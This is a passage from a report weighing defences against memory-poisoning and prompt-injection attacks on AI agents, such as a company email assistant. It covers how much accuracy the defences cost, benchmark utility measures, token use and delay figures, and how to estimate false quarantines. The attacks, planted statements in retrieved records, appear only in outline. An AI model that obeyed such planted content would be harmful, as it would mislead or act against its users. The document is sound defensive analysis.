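The study then marked the records containing the answers as untrusted and planted no poison. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, and the ranking removed every needed record for all 120 questions. The agent mostly replied that it didn't know, which is better than a false answer. The weaker setting avoided such a large drop in accuracy but gave no measurable protection against the planted statements.

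In the company assistant, a supplier's delivery date may exist only in an email from that supplier. With the stronger setting, the assistant might never find the date. The study proposes but does not implement a limit on how many of the retrieved records may come from untrusted sources, for example three in ten.

An average can also hide a task that has become impossible. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the harmonic mean of the email assistant's success rates on its seven kinds of harmless task, which is zero if any one rate is zero. For Gemini with the chat index, the harmonic mean is zero under both the information-flow labels and the ban on saving memories after reading email, even though the average is 71%. Under the length limit, the weakest defence against the attack, the harmonic mean is 88%.

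Which defence interferes least with ordinary use depends on what the user does. Das and colleagues found that the ban on saving gave the best balance for people who mainly want the assistant to remember things, while storing only the user's own messages was better for those who mainly use it for email.

### Tokens and waiting time

Bhowmik's token figures depend on how often an agent writes and reads. Each run had 750 turns to screen and 2,550 retrieved memories to judge, or about 3.4 memories per turn. The company assistant retrieves 20 records for every one it adds. If its calls are the same size as Bhowmik's, the read-time check would use about 12 times as many tokens as the write-time check, compared with twice as many in Bhowmik's runs. Reusing saved verdicts would lower that ratio.

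Delays vary even more than token use. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) timed defences on an agent answering multi-step questions. Averaged over four models, a task took 23 seconds without a defence, 29 seconds with a model that audits the retrieved memory, and 78 seconds with A-MemGuard, which has the model reason about each memory separately. The paper's own small detector added no time on average. All these times were measured during attacks, so they could differ somewhat in ordinary traffic.

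Checks that don't call a large language model can be very quick. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), a query took 1,912 milliseconds, almost all of it spent generating the answer. The defence took between 5 and 35 milliseconds. The pattern rules in Aegis take tens of microseconds, while the DeBERTa-based detectors take about 200 milliseconds.

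Published times are hard to apply to another system. *ReliabilityRAG* reports that its filter adds less than a second per query, but *GuardRAG* (2026) measured 11.3 seconds for a whole query with the same defence. The contradiction check in Kumar and Sahaym's table, which follows ReliabilityRAG's approach, took over 7 seconds without a graphics card. The company would have to time a check on its own machines and add any delay from locks or epoch validation.

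### Costs that nobody has measured

Bhowmik didn't test any action-time checks. Leong's 129 legitimate emails give some idea of how often such a check would interrupt normal work, but they don't show how long people wait for an approval or how carefully they read the request. The token and latency figures also leave out the reviewers' time, which could easily cost more than the computing.

Bhowmik's conversations were short and informal, with 150 turns each. No comparable measurement exists for a store of contracts, invoices and supplier emails that has been growing for a year. The share of poisoned records in such a store is unknown too, so a company can't calculate how many of its alarms will be real.

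The assistant's operator can measure its own false quarantine rate before a check starts blocking anything. The check could log its verdicts for a week without acting on them, which would cover about 7,000 new records and 140,000 retrievals. Someone could then read a random sample of the flagged records together with their sources. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2 out of 50 drops were justified, the 95% interval for the true share of justified drops would run from 0.5% to almost 14%.
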